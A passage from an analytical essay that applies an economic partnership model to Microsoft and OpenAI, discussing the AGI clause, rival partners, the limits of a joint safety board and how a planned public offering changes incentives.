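OpenAI could have threatened to withhold its *next* model, but it was in a poor position to do so in late 2022 because it was about to receive Microsoft's $10 billion commitment. Microsoft's contribution may therefore have mattered by making OpenAI reluctant to object, though no published evidence shows that it did.

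The partners are also hard to label as "cautious" or "bold". OpenAI reportedly urged caution over India and the launch of Bing's chatbot, but Molo accused OpenAI's chief executive of skipping a review of GPT-4 Turbo. A company may be stricter about its partner's releases than about its own.

### What the model leaves out

Unlike the partners in Bowen and colleagues' model, Microsoft and OpenAI earned money from each generation of models while OpenAI worked on the next. This income made the original AGI clause acceptable to Microsoft, but it also gave the companies something to fight over every year. They could discover their disagreements before reaching AGI, and use the payments and rights they already had to bargain.

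The model also leaves out *rival partners*. OpenAI could find other suppliers of computing power, and Microsoft could pursue AGI with other developers after October 2025. A new partner can change the scope a company wants as well as its bargaining position. In the earlier worked case, a more productive partner would have raised the low-cost partner's ideal scope. By the same reasoning, access to more suppliers could have led OpenAI to want a larger project than it did when it depended on Microsoft.

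Rival partners can also make safety rules harder to maintain. A joint safety board covers only its member companies. If OpenAI supplies a model to several cloud providers, each could deploy it in its own products, and a board shared with Microsoft would have no authority over the other providers.

Shareholders can also collect some of their reward before the project is finished. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*, published in April 2026, mentions OpenAI's plan to go public later that year. Owners can sell listed shares whenever buyers are optimistic about the project. A partner that plans to sell has less reason to care whether the final system is good or safe, and more reason to care what investors expect next year.

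A public offering would also have made the AGI clause awkward, because investors would have had to value a company whose largest partner might lose its revenue share after a decision by an unnamed panel applying an unpublished definition. OpenAI said the April revision was meant to provide "greater predictability" and did not mention a public offering. The planned offering may have been one reason for the change, but OpenAI's wish to sell its products through other cloud providers would have been reason enough to renegotiate.
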